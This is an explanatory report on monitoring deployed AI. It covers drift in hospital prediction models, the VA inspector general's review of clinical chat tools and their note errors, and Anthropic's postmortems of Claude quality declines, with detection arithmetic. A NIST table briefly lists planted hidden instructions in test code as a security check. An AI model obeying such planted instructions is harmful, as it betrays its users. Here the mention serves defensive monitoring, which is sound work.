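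For both reasons, a model's accuracy after launch is hard to interpret. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows more generally that a model can keep a good AUC while its use harms patients, and that a falling AUC can be a sign of benefit. For example, if doctors gave less treatment to patients whom a model expected to die, more of those patients would die and the predictions would look accurate.

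Ansari and colleagues discuss several remedies. The hospital could hide the alerts for randomly chosen patients and evaluate the model on those patients, but this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the alerts. It could track deaths instead, but those also depend on the season, on other changes in care and on whether staff act on the alerts. The method Ansari and colleagues propose estimates how many cases the extra treatment prevented and adds them back, which would restore the missing ten in the example above. It requires knowing how well the treatment works and which other factors influenced doctors' decisions. It also handles only one prediction per patient or stay, so it doesn't yet suit a model that updates its score every 15 minutes.

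A silent test before launch avoids the problem because scores that nobody sees can't affect treatment. Mass General Brigham ran one for more than five months, and weekly checks found no drift. A hospital should keep such results as a baseline and test each new version in the same way. The four systems in the other study couldn't run a silent test because they already depended on the alerts for patient care.

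### How many hospitals check, and what regulators require

In 2023, about 65% of American hospitals in a national survey used predictive models, and 61% of those had evaluated them on their own data, according to MedTech Dive. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 79% of the hospitals that used such models reported some evaluation or monitoring after launch, but only 58% did this for all or most of their models. Another 18% didn't know. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and the answers don't show what they measured or how often they checked. Some might have counted a yearly review as monitoring, which would have been little use in April 2020.

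The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices, but US law exempts certain programs that support clinicians' decisions, so not every hospital prediction tool needs FDA approval. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after deployment. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes such surveillance as "rarely funded and even more rarely mandated".

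The FDA has a reporting system for problems with devices, but it depends on someone recognising that the device was at fault. When a model fails to flag a septic patient, staff may have no reason to suspect the software. The agency also lets manufacturers agree on a change plan in advance, so they can update a model within set limits. Such a plan governs deliberate changes, but drift can reduce a model's accuracy without any update.

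European rules are stricter, at least as written. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to plan and carry out surveillance of their devices after sale, and the AI Act will add duties for high-risk devices in August 2028. The hospital would still need its own checks, because a manufacturer doesn't automatically learn which patients developed sepsis.

A useful plan states in advance which results require action. *SMART*, a proposed documentation format for clinical AI, includes an example with a review every three months and a new validation if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the prevalence shifts by more than 10%. For a sepsis model, three months is too long to wait for the first check, and a low AUC could mean that the alerts are preventing sepsis. The hospital should also check the number of alerts every week. If the AUC falls, clinicians should review a sample of cases before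 the hospital replaces the model, to see whether early treatment explains the decline.

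## Clinical chat tools at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs one of the country's largest health systems, gave its staff two AI chat tools but had no way to measure how often clinicians used them in patient care. It also had no reliable way to learn about the tools' mistakes.

In October 2025, VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the department's independent watchdog, began reviewing the use of generative AI at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the part of VA that provides health care. OIG published a warning in January 2026, before the review was finished. According to this memorandum, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), VHA had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat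 Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June.

The inspectors interviewed VA leaders and read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes. They did not measure the tools' error rates, so the review can't show whether any patient was harmed. They also used one of the tools, Copilot Chat, to go through their own evidence. They wrote standard prompts, had colleagues review them, and checked the output against the originals. VA did not require this kind of testing for the prompts that clinicians used on patients' notes.

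### How clinicians used the tools

VA allows staff to use two chat tools with patient information. One is VA GPT, which VA built itself. The other is Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which summarised some customers' confidential emails in early 2026. A clinician pastes in material such as the transcript of a visit, adds a prompt, and can copy the answer into the patient's health record.

Neither tool could search the web during the review, so their medical knowledge could be out of date. VHA has since reported that Copilot Chat has web search turned on, which may help with outdated knowledge but also adds an outside recipient to the data-flow map.

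VA had signed up more than 95,000 users for VA GPT by early 2026, according to MeriTalk, but nobody knows how many used it for clinical work. Some news outlets reported that 15,000 staff were using the chat tools. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) suggests that the outlets added up the active users of two online discussion sites about AI (10,997 and 4,835). Those counts show interest in the tools but not clinical use.

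The best evidence of clinical use is an app in which staff shared their prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 (59%) were clinical: 56 for drafting notes, 17 for summarising a patient's care and six for other purposes. Staff chose which prompts to share, so the clinical share of all prompts could be much higher or lower. Nobody at VA centrally checked the prompts or the answers they produced.

### The high-impact category

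In April 2025 the White House budget office set rules for AI in federal agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known by its number, M-25-21. The strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI is presumed to be high-impact in certain uses, including patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. If an agency disagrees in a particular case, an official must explain why in writing.

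An agency with a high-impact use must:

1. test the AI before deployment, under conditions that reflect real use;
2. complete an impact assessment;
3. monitor performance and harmful effects;
4. train the people who use it;
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
6. give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
7. collect feedback from users and the public.

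The impact assessment covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on the public, the costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. Agencies had until April 2026 to document all seven practices, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing.

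These duties would have covered much of what was missing at VA. But the memorandum sets no maximum error rate or monitoring frequency, so an agency could formally comply with a yearly check.

### Classifying the tool instead of its use

VA did not classify either chat tool as high-impact. Its AI inventory describes VA GPT as an aid for administrative tasks, and its AI leaders told the inspectors that the tools were like search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas these tools write new text. A doctor can follow a link and judge the page it leads to, but can't tell by reading a generated note which details came from the visit and which the model added.

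VA treated another tool with a similar function very differently. Its Ambient AI Scribe listens to a visit and drafts the note.

| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The conversation during the visit | Any text the clinician pastes in |
| Main clinical output | A draft note | A draft note or a summary of care |
| High-impact? | Yes | No |
| Testing before use | Required | Not required |
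| Impact assessment and monitoring | Required | Not required |

VA even classifies the public chatbot on its website as high-impact, as Air Force Times reported.

VA could argue that a draft note is not a principal basis for any decision. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that, after the January memorandum, an official said clinicians use AI only for support and staff always make the decisions. Under M-25-21, AI can play a part in health care without being high-impact, and a prompt that corrects a note's spelling would be an example. But M-25-21 also specifies that human oversight doesn't by itself take a use out of the category, and the next doctor may choose a treatment because of what the note contains. VA's argument would apply equally to the scribe, which VA classified as high-impact.

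VA's 2025 inventory lists 367 uses of AI, 215 of them high-impact. It lists none in the separate category for uses that VA presumed to be high-impact but decided were not, so there is no public sign that anyone wrote down a reason for exempting clinical notes.

The classification was also hard to correct. M-25-21 requires monitoring that can detect changes in how people use a system, but only for systems that are already high-impact. An agency that classifies a tool as administrative therefore has no duty to look for clinical use. VA could have learned of the clinical use without monitoring, because its own AI offices gave presentations on using generative AI in health care and wrote instructions for drafting clinical notes with VA GPT.

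A better rule would classify each combination of tool and task. Drafting a staff newsletter in VA GPT would need no review, while drafting a visit note would get the same review as the scribe. VA would not need a new review for every prompt, since under M-25-21 agencies are to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. VA could have reused much of the scribe's assessment and added tests of the most common prompts.

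### How errors appear in generated notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 doctors used it to draft 7,545 notes. Of these drafts, 356 were evaluated, and each error was rated from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

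| Error | Example | Share of drafts | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The note leaves out a CT scan that the doctor discussed | 18.0% | 7 of 64 |
| Invention (hallucination) | The note includes a history of osteoporosis without any evidence | 11.5% | 9 of 41 |
| Wrong inclusion or attribution | The note lists a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's | 9.3% | 5 of 33 |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no reported errors, but 19 (5.3%) contained at least one that could cause serious harm. The doctors were volunteers who judged notes of their own visits, usually a few hours later, so they could have missed omissions of details they had forgotten.

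AI-drafted notes can attribute information to the wrong person, particularly when several people speak. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Another draft included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy after a nurse came into the room. A chat tool that works from a transcript could make the same mistake if the transcript doesn't identify the speakers correctly.

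The inspectors cited another study, by Asgari and colleagues (2025), which found inventions in 1.5% of generated sentences and classified 44% of these as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. It found that 3.5% of sentences with relevant information were missing from the output, and classified 17% of these omissions as major. In both studies, omissions were more common but inventions were more often serious.

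A low error rate per sentence can mean a much higher rate per note. If 0.66% of sentences contain a major invention (44% of 1.5%), a 30-sentence note has about an 18% chance of containing at least one, assuming the errors are independent. They probably cluster in difficult notes, so fewer notes would be affected.

Neither study tested VA's chat tools, whose error rates remain unknown. However, VHA researchers have compared AI scribes with people, giving recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing their source. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care*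 (2026).

Other evidence is more favourable. The review *For the record* describes studies in which AI notes scored well for organisation and thoroughness, and reviewers often preferred them. The VHA test also compared unedited AI drafts with finished human notes, although clinicians are supposed to correct a draft before signing it. The safety of these tools therefore depends heavily on how well clinicians review the drafts.

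### Why a busy reader misses the errors

Nothing in the note shows that a detail was omitted, so the reader has to remember what should be there. Invented details are easier to check in principle, but they appear in the same fluent medical language as the rest of the note.

Summaries are even harder to check. A doctor who asks for a summary of a long record often hasn't read the record, and would have to read it to check the summary properly, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

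Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with draft replies, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates. Depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to address it adequately, yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The study was a small simulation, but it shows that reviewers' confidence in drafts is poor evidence that they are catching the errors.

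Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The error rate of 12 in 40 is artificial, and nobody has directly tested whether fluent text makes the bias worse. Still, an instruction to "review the output carefully" is a weak control if it is the only one.

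Doctors at Davis made no changes to 15% of the 960 drafts that had editing data. The average share of words changed ranged from 2% to 69% across doctors. Some of this variation may reflect personal style, but a hospital that knew only that "a clinician reviews every note" would not have seen it.

### No mention of AI in the safety reports

VA staff report medical errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which VA shares with the military's Defense Health Agency. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

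An empty search result doesn't show that the tools are safe. Suppose VA clinicians drafted 100,000 notes a year with them, 5.3% of the drafts contained a serious error and clinicians left 15% of the drafts unchanged, as at Davis. If faulty drafts were as likely as others to be left unchanged, about 800 notes a year would enter patients' records with a serious error. The number could be lower, because doctors may leave a draft alone when it is correct, or higher, because they may edit a draft and still miss its worst error. Either way, an empty search result would more likely reflect how people report errors than how often errors occur.

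One reason is that the system had no category for AI. If a patient receives the wrong dose because of an AI-generated note, the safety manager may record a medication error and never learn how the note was written. VA also doesn't label AI-drafted notes, so investigators can't find them afterwards.

In 2025, VHA's National Center for Patient Safety, which oversees its patient safety programmes, asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the system's list of causes but got no formal decision. The leaders who introduced the chat tools had not coordinated with the center on the tools' clinical use. The center's AI lead recalled only one meeting about AI with VHA's digital health office.

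### The case for fast access

VA's leaders had reasons for moving quickly. The memorandum that created the high-impact category also orders agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements. One VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level".

The possible benefits are also large. VA (2025) estimated that the VA GPT pilot saved each user about ten hours a month at a cost of $1.25. Later surveys suggested savings of two to three hours a week, and more than 70% of users reported greater job satisfaction. These surveys rely on users' own estimates, and the published figures don't show whether users subtracted the time needed to check the output properly. But even a much smaller saving would give clinicians more time for patients. An approved tool also gives staff less reason to paste patients' details into a public chatbot.

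The "lowest reasonable level" for detecting patterns of error is the department as a whole, because a clinician in one hospital can't know that colleagues in three others have found the same error. A clinician is still the right person to correct an individual note, and light rules make sense for a staff newsletter. Recording which notes came from a chat tool would not delay anyone's access to the tool.

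### The recommendations and VA's response

The inspectors did not ask VA to withdraw the tools. They recommended that the head of VHA, the under secretary for health:

1. review how staff use the chat tools, define the permitted clinical uses and decide who is responsible for oversight;
2. evaluate whether safeguards for high-impact tools, such as the scribe, should also apply to the chat tools in clinical work;
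3. build AI risks into existing patient safety programmes and train staff to recognise and report AI-related events.

VHA agreed with the second and third recommendations and agreed "in principle" with the first. It set April 2027 as the target date for all three. It promised guidance on testing, impact assessments, monitoring and training for clinical uses. After the January memorandum, the patient safety center gained a seat on an AI subcommittee and began planning an AI category in the reporting system and a campaign to encourage reports.

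The plan is sensible, but April 2027 is 15 months after the inspectors' first warning, and the published response sets no interim limits on clinical use. The people responsible have also changed. Bureaucracy Times reports that VA's chief AI officer announced his departure in March 2026 and that the under secretary who signed the response resigned in July. Meanwhile, VA is gradually expanding the scribe after pilots it considers successful (Robles, 2026, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*).

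### What an error-reporting route needs

A new category in the reporting system is only one of four necessary parts. The rules in the last column are suggestions.

| Part | VA's position in the June 2026 report | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a reportable error | In preparation | Generated text that is wrong, incomplete or about the wrong person and could have changed someone's care, even if the clinician corrected it |
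| Place to report it | AI category planned | The existing system, with a shortcut in the chat tool |
| Link to the tool and version | None | The report automatically includes the tool, model version, prompt and original draft |
| Someone who must act | Committees report progress to the under secretary | A named officer reviews serious reports within one working day and can withdraw a prompt or turn off the tool |

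The definition should include errors that clinicians catch, because the next reader may miss the same fault. Reporting also has to be quick. VA could use a short form like the one at Davis, where doctors took a median of 38 seconds to enter an evaluation of a draft.

The link to the tool lets investigators connect events that look unrelated. Suppose a popular shared prompt asks for a summary in five bullet points, and the model tends to omit recent medication changes to fit. Three hospitals each report a medication error. If every report includes the prompt, an analyst can see the connection and withdraw the prompt that day. If the reports leave it out, the three errors are hard to pick out and connect among 180,000 reports.

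Labels on AI-drafted notes would also let VA count those notes and calculate the rate of reports. Twenty reports would be a rate of 1% if staff had drafted 2,000 notes with AI, but 0.01% if they had drafted 200,000. Labelling is harder with a chat tool than with a scribe, because clinicians copy the text into the record themselves. VA could add a button that inserts the chat tool's answer into the record with a label. If it keeps the chat logs, it could also search existing notes for text copied from the tool's answers.

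VA's planned guidance will include penalties for inappropriate use of the tools. But a doctor who fears punishment for pasting the wrong information into a chat tool is less likely to report any error that results. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related events. VA could protect people who promptly report their own mistakes and reserve penalties for deliberate or repeated misuse.

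The named officer needs a deadline that starts when the report arrives. Like the EU's deadlines for serious incidents, this deadline would never start for an error that nobody notices.

VA therefore also needs checks that don't depend on anyone noticing errors. Each month, reviewers could compare a random sample of signed notes with the transcripts or records they were based on. VA could repeat Biro and colleagues' test in a training system by planting errors in drafts and measuring how many its own clinicians catch. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of drafts that doctors leave unedited. If that share rose from 15% to 40% but the drafts hadn't improved, doctors would probably be checking less carefully, and the hospital could act before anyone reported harm.

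## How Anthropic missed declines in Claude's quality

Users complained in August 2025, and again in March 2026, that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Anthropic had plenty of reports, unlike VA, whose search found no error reports that mentioned AI, but it still took weeks to find the faults. Both times it published a detailed account with dates, so outsiders can estimate its detection delays.

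### Three infrastructure faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip. It sells access through its own apps and API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three overlapping faults that affected different versions of Claude, including Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5.

The first was a routing error. On 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read much more text at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests there, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Users sent to a wrong server usually stayed on it for follow-up messages. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.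 For customers who bought access through Amazon, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The second fault was a misconfiguration that, from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or parts of words) that made no sense in context. English answers could then contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. To generate text, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks one of the more likely ones. Anthropic spreads this work over many chips, and some steps used less precise numbers than others. As a result, different steps could rank different tokens as most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote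 the code, believed it had removed the cause, and took the workaround out. Removing the workaround exposed a different fault, in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests the chips process together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

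### Three product changes in 2026

A member of the Claude Code team said on the forum Hacker News that a smaller fault in the product lasted from 26 to 28 January 2026. The problems that began in March lasted much longer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces them to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. Long thinking had made the program look frozen. In this case, the company's tests correctly showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. After users complained, it made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

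The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasons for an edit. Anthropic meant the change to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, but the bug cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

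The third change, on 16 April, added a line to the prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

### The detection delays

Anthropic gives the date it repaired each fault but seldom the date it recognised the fault. It must have recognised each fault by the time it made the repair, so the repair date is the latest possible date of recognition.

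| Fault | Began | Recognised | Repaired | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting, Sonnet 4 | 5 August 2025 | Between late August and 4 September | From 4 September | At most 30 days |
| Corrupted output, Sonnet 4 | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 2 September | 8 days |
| Compiler error, Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | By 4 September | 4 September | At most 10 days |
| Compiler error, Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | By 12 September | 12 September | At most 18 days |
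| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | By 7 April | 7 April | At most 34 days |
| Discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | By 10 April | 10 April | At most 15 days |
| Length limit | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 20 April | At most 4 days |

Anthropic did not finish rolling out the misrouting fix to its own platforms and Google's until 16 September. The rollout to Amazon's was still under way when Anthropic published its account.

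Anthropic caught part of the corrupted output sooner. On 29 August it announced that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for a period, 56.5 hours by Willison's count, and that it had rolled back the update that caused this. The dates match those of the corrupted output, so this was probably the same fault, but Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text until 2 September.

Visible failures take far less time to find than silent ones. When Sonnet 4 began returning errors on 4 September 2025, Anthropic announced the problem after 19 minutes and had dealt with it after 25 (Anthropic, *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.0*, 2025). On 27 November 2026, it deployed a fix for errors in a newer model six minutes after its first public notice (Anthropic, *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026).

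### Why Anthropic's own checks missed the faults

In 2025, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance figures and spot checks to check for problems with Claude. It also released updates to a small "canary" group first, then to the remaining users if nothing went wrong. Anthropic concedes that it depended too much on noisy evaluations. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can still pass a task that a fault has disrupted.

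A staged release protects users only if the fault occurs in the first group and someone can measure it there. The compiler error depended on batch size, and a group with little traffic may never produce the batches that trigger it. The 29 August change was a routine adjustment to traffic, so when complaints jumped that day, staff did not immediately connect them to it.

In 2026, staff use of Claude Code failed to give Anthropic early warning, partly because many staff ran different builds from the public's. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce the bug that discarded Claude's reasoning, and one of them hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public build. The bug had already passed human and automated code review and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and few automated tests would include such a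 long pause.

Even a well-run benchmark can measure the wrong thing. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes that AI wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic grading. They would have rejected many changes that the grader passed. A fault that makes code clumsier without breaking it could therefore cause developers to complain without lowering the benchmark score.

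After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its live servers. These measures may have helped the following spring, when it could immediately confirm that its servers and API were working. But the new faults were in the product running on top of them. The company has since promised to have more staff use the public build, to run broad evaluations for every prompt change, and to release risky changes gradually.

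### How many trials a small decline requires

The following figures are illustrative, since Anthropic has not published its success rates or sample sizes. Suppose Claude Code completes 70% of a set of test tasks and an update reduces this to 67%. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the power of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level). The number of trials it needs for each version is roughly:

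Trials = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p is the old success rate and q is the new one. The difference is squared, so a decline half as large needs about four times as many trials. The same formula covers a fault that halves the success rate but affects only some requests:

| Situation | Average success rate after the fault | Trials per version |
|---|---|---|
| Every task slightly harder | 67% | About 3,760 |
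| Success halved on 0.8% of requests | 69.7% | About 420,000 |
| Success halved on 16% of requests | 64.4% | About 1,100 |
| Success halved, affected servers tested separately | 35% | About 28 |

A fault that affects 0.8% of requests barely changes the average success rate. On the affected servers, though, success has fallen from 70% to 35%, which a few dozen trials would show. If the company tests 20 groups of servers separately, it needs a stricter threshold for each group to avoid frequent false alarms. This raises the requirement to about 54 trials per group, or roughly 1,100 in all, still a tiny fraction of 420,000. Testers who can't choose the server can still record which one answered, and about 3,500 ordinary requests would include 28 from the faulty group.

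Test results should also be recorded with the software version and the type of session. Reasoning was discarded only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test suite without such sessions would have missed the problem however many trials it ran. Comparing sessions that had been idle with those that hadn't might have made the difference obvious.

An outside tracker shows how hard this is on a small budget. It runs Claude Code on software tasks every day and was created in response to Anthropic's 2025 account, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. In April 2026, a user in the Hacker News discussion *Issue* pointed out that the tracker showed no problem, although two of the three changes were then in effect. In an earlier Hacker News discussion, one of SWE-bench's creators had noted that the tracker seemed to use only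 50 tasks, once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Collecting 3,760 results takes 75 days at 50 a day, but two and a half days if 300 tasks are run five times a day. Repeating a task measures performance on that task more precisely but adds no new kinds of work, so the choice of tasks still matters.

### Why users noticed first

A user on a faulty server directly experiences the fall in Claude's success rate from 70% to 35%. If that user gives Claude 20 tasks in a day, about seven succeed instead of 14. At the normal 70% rate, a result that bad would happen by chance only about once in 800 days.

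The provider has to find these users among everyone else. Suppose a million people each submit 20 tasks. About 1,300 of them will have seven successes or fewer through bad luck alone. If a fault halves the success rate for 8,000 people (0.8%) who stay on the wrong servers all day, about 4,800 of them will also have seven successes or fewer. A single complaint can't show that there is a fault, because unlucky and affected users would write much the same message. But a count of complaints can reveal it, because the number of people with cause to complain rises almost fivefold, while average success falls by only 0.3 percentage points.

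Only a fraction of dissatisfied users report problems, and publicity encourages others to report them too. Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish the reports of early August 2025 from normal variation, and it investigated only when they became more frequent and persistent. It began another investigation in early March 2026, but its evaluations and its staff's own use did not initially reproduce the problems.

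Some users supported their complaints with data. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. It covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. According to the analysis, Claude Code had begun to read less of the surrounding code before editing files, and it made more mistakes and needed more correction.

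Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data, because the program had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning. Anthropic's later account supports the complaint about quality, but not the accusation that the company reduced the model's reasoning when demand was high. In the analysis, the decline begins in late February, before any of the three changes, so other causes may have contributed, such as an update in early February that let the model set the length of its own reasoning.

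*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) concludes that the complaints were well founded and that the models themselves were not to blame. It is less clear how much worse the product became. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality. The only figure in Anthropic's account is the 3% for the length limit, and the two can't be compared without knowing which tasks each test used.

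### Privacy and diagnosis

Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects customers' code and documents, which may be confidential, but in 2025 it also kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

A provider can learn a lot about a model's quality without reading users' conversations. For each request, it can record the server, the software version and the time since the user's last message, then check whether users click "thumbs down" more often for some of these than for others. It can also run invented conversations on the live servers, since these contain no customer data. A program can count English answers that contain Thai characters without showing the answers to anyone. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

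*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity could help to identify its user, even if the technical record contains no name. The provider should therefore keep only the fields it needs for comparisons, limit who can see them and delete them on a schedule. If engineers need the text of a conversation, they can ask the user to submit it.

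### What practitioners told NIST

The work by Rao and colleagues is NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026. It draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers, and divides monitoring into six categories. The last column gives examples for a software company that uses a coding agent.

| Category | Question | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Success on fixed test tasks |
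| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Errors and response times for each server |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Developers' reports, and how often they undo the agent's edits |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Hidden instructions planted in test code |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and policies? | Data transfers compared with the contract |
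| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether junior developers still learn to find faults |

The 2025 misrouting had an operational cause, but it affected functionality. If one team monitors the servers and another runs the test tasks, both may miss the connection, so each test result should include the server and version that produced it. Practitioners described logs scattered across several systems as one of the main obstacles to operational monitoring.

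They also reported a lack of trusted standards, good datasets with known answers, and agreed baselines and thresholds for action. Some struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. Others warned that people ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. The workshops left basic questions open, including who should monitor, how often, and who must fix any problems found.

These are participants' views, which the researchers took from notes, so they can't show how common each problem is. AI 800-4 also gives no sample sizes or alarm limits. A deployer can use the six categories to check for missing subjects, but must write its own detection plan.

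### A detection plan

Suppose a company has 300 developers who use a coding agent from an outside provider. Its plan might look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Live test tasks | Run 100 fixed tasks three times each night. Normally 210 of the 300 runs succeed. Raise an alarm below 190. |
| Service check | Send a simple request every minute. Raise an alarm after five failures in a row. |
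| User reports | Put a "worse than usual" button in the tool. Normally four people a day use it. Raise an alarm at ten. |
| Named responder | The engineer on duty answers every alarm within one working hour and can suspend the agent. |
| Rollback | Repeat the 300 runs after a test alarm. If fewer than 190 succeed again, return to the last version that passed. |

The test tasks must run through the same application, settings and type of account that the developers use. Fullscript's *Benchmarking the agents that write our code* describes a sound way to prepare them. The agent gets a description of the problem and the project's ordinary instructions, but not the correct fix or the tests. Fullscript adds a task only after confirming that its hidden test fails on the unrepaired code. Some tasks contain a subtle trap, because models differ most on these. After the events of 2026, a set should also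 include a session that pauses for more than an hour.

With a limit of 190, chance alone would set off the nightly alarm about once in 200 nights. If success fell to 60%, the alarm would go off on the first night about 87% of the time. If it fell to 67%, the alarm would go off on only about 8% of nights, so the company also has to add up results over time, as a hospital can with a cumulative sum chart. Detecting a three-point fall from a well-established baseline of 70%, with the same power as before, takes about 1,860 runs, or just over six nights.

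The service check would catch an outage within minutes but none of the faults in Anthropic's two accounts. User reports cover unusual work that no test includes. If developers report independently, an alarm set at ten reports a day would go off on about one ordinary working day in 120. If a fault tripled the usual number of reports, the alarm would go off on about three days out of four. The form should automatically record the version and session so that each report can be linked to the tool, a link VA also needs. If reports jump, the responder should examine individual cases even if the nightly tests look normal.

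A provider can use the same arithmetic to decide how long each stage of a release should last. If its first group of users produces 500 graded tasks a day, it needs about eight days to collect the 3,760 results needed to detect a three-point fall. Anthropic has promised such "soak periods" for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. Long stages also delay useful improvements, so they make most sense for changes to prompts, defaults and memory, which can affect every task.

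### When the provider changes the system without notice

Anthropic disclosed at least one of the 2026 changes, the lower reasoning effort in Claude Code. Cherny said that Anthropic had announced it in a pop-up, and the public changelog also listed it, but many users complained that Anthropic had not highlighted it. A deployer should have someone read the changelog and rerun the test tasks for each new version. The changelog can't include faults that Anthropic doesn't know about. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident, because a detailed explanation weeks later comes too late to help them.

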